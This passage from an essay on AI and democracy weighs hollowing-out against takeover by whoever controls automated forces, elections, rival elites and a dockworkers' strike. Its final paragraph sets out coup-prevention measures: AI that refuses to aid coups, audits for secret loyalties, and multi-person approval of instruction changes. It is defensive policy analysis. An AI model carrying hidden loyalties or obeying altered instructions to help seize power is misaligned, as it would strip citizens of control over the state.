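A country could also recover more easily from hollowing out than from a takeover. Hungary's voters were able to remove a government that had spent 16 years weakening their institutions because it still counted the votes and left when it lost. Voters could reverse hollowing out in the same way if the winner of an election still had authority over the machines' instructions and the people who controlled the machines. After a takeover by someone with an automated army, there might be no more elections.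 Hollowing out could also lead to a takeover, since a public that no longer pays attention to how the state works may not notice who has gained control of the state's weapons.

### Who would control the machines?

One reply is that elected governments may control the new systems and use them for the public's benefit. Boix considers a full democratic crisis unlikely in rich countries. He expects elections to "re-equilibrate" democracy, meaning that politicians who fear defeat will respond to the problems AI causes, for example by paying for education or blocking some uses of the technology. He also expects countries with working constitutions and strong civil societies to stop governments and companies from abusing AI. If AI makes everyone richer, the wealthy may mind high taxes less, but they may also find it easier to move digital assets abroad, which would limit what voters could take from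 them.

Boix supports this by observing that none of the 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007 occurred above an income of $10,000 per person. Hungary and Turkey have since weakened that evidence. His argument about elections has a more basic limit, because fear of defeat makes politicians respond to voters only if they expect to have to leave office when they lose. He himself adds the condition that the wealthy must not have captured the politicians. Re-equilibration therefore answers the economic shock of automation well, but it assumes that somebody can still enforce the result of an election.

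Rival elites might preserve elections even if revolt were impossible. Companies, regional governments, parties and branches of the armed forces could each control some of the AI systems, with none strong enough to rule alone. Carvalho notes that cheap AI would make this more likely, because small organisations and even individuals could run powerful systems. This fits Przeworski's theory that evenly matched rivals prefer elections to a fight. But the rivals might take turns in power and give everyone else very little, as in the minimalist democracies that Bidner and colleagues describe. The balance could also be brief. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in AI might make it permanent, for instance by filing huge numbers of broad patents or shaping regulations in its favour.

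Citizens could also demand protection now, while they still have leverage. In October 2024 tens of thousands of American dockworkers went on strike, partly over automation, and closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Their next contract kept a ban on fully automated terminals. Their position resembled that of the citizens in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, who demand the vote while they have power because they expect to lose it. But the contract expires in 2030, and the dockworkers may have less power when they negotiate the next one.

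Rules can outlast citizens' leverage only if someone else enforces them, so the most useful rules may be those that spread control before citizens lose that leverage. Boix proposes independent agencies to supervise how states and companies use personal data. He also suggests that, if AI leaves many people permanently without work, each person could receive some capital at birth, funded by a tax on robots. Citizens would then own part of the automated economy even if it didn't need their labour. Both measures depend on a state that obeys its own laws, because a ruler with nothing to fear could abolish the agencies and confiscate the capital.

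Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend building AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, checking them for secret loyalties and making sure that no single person commands most of the automated forces. Machines could be better than people at refusing, because an official who disobeys has to wonder whether his colleagues will do the same, whereas thousands of machines with the same instructions would all refuse together. But they would also all obey if someone changed those instructions. A country could require 20 people from different institutions to approve any change, which would preserve some of the protection it now gets from needing 20 officials. As with human officials, this would fail if one leader could appoint most of the 20.
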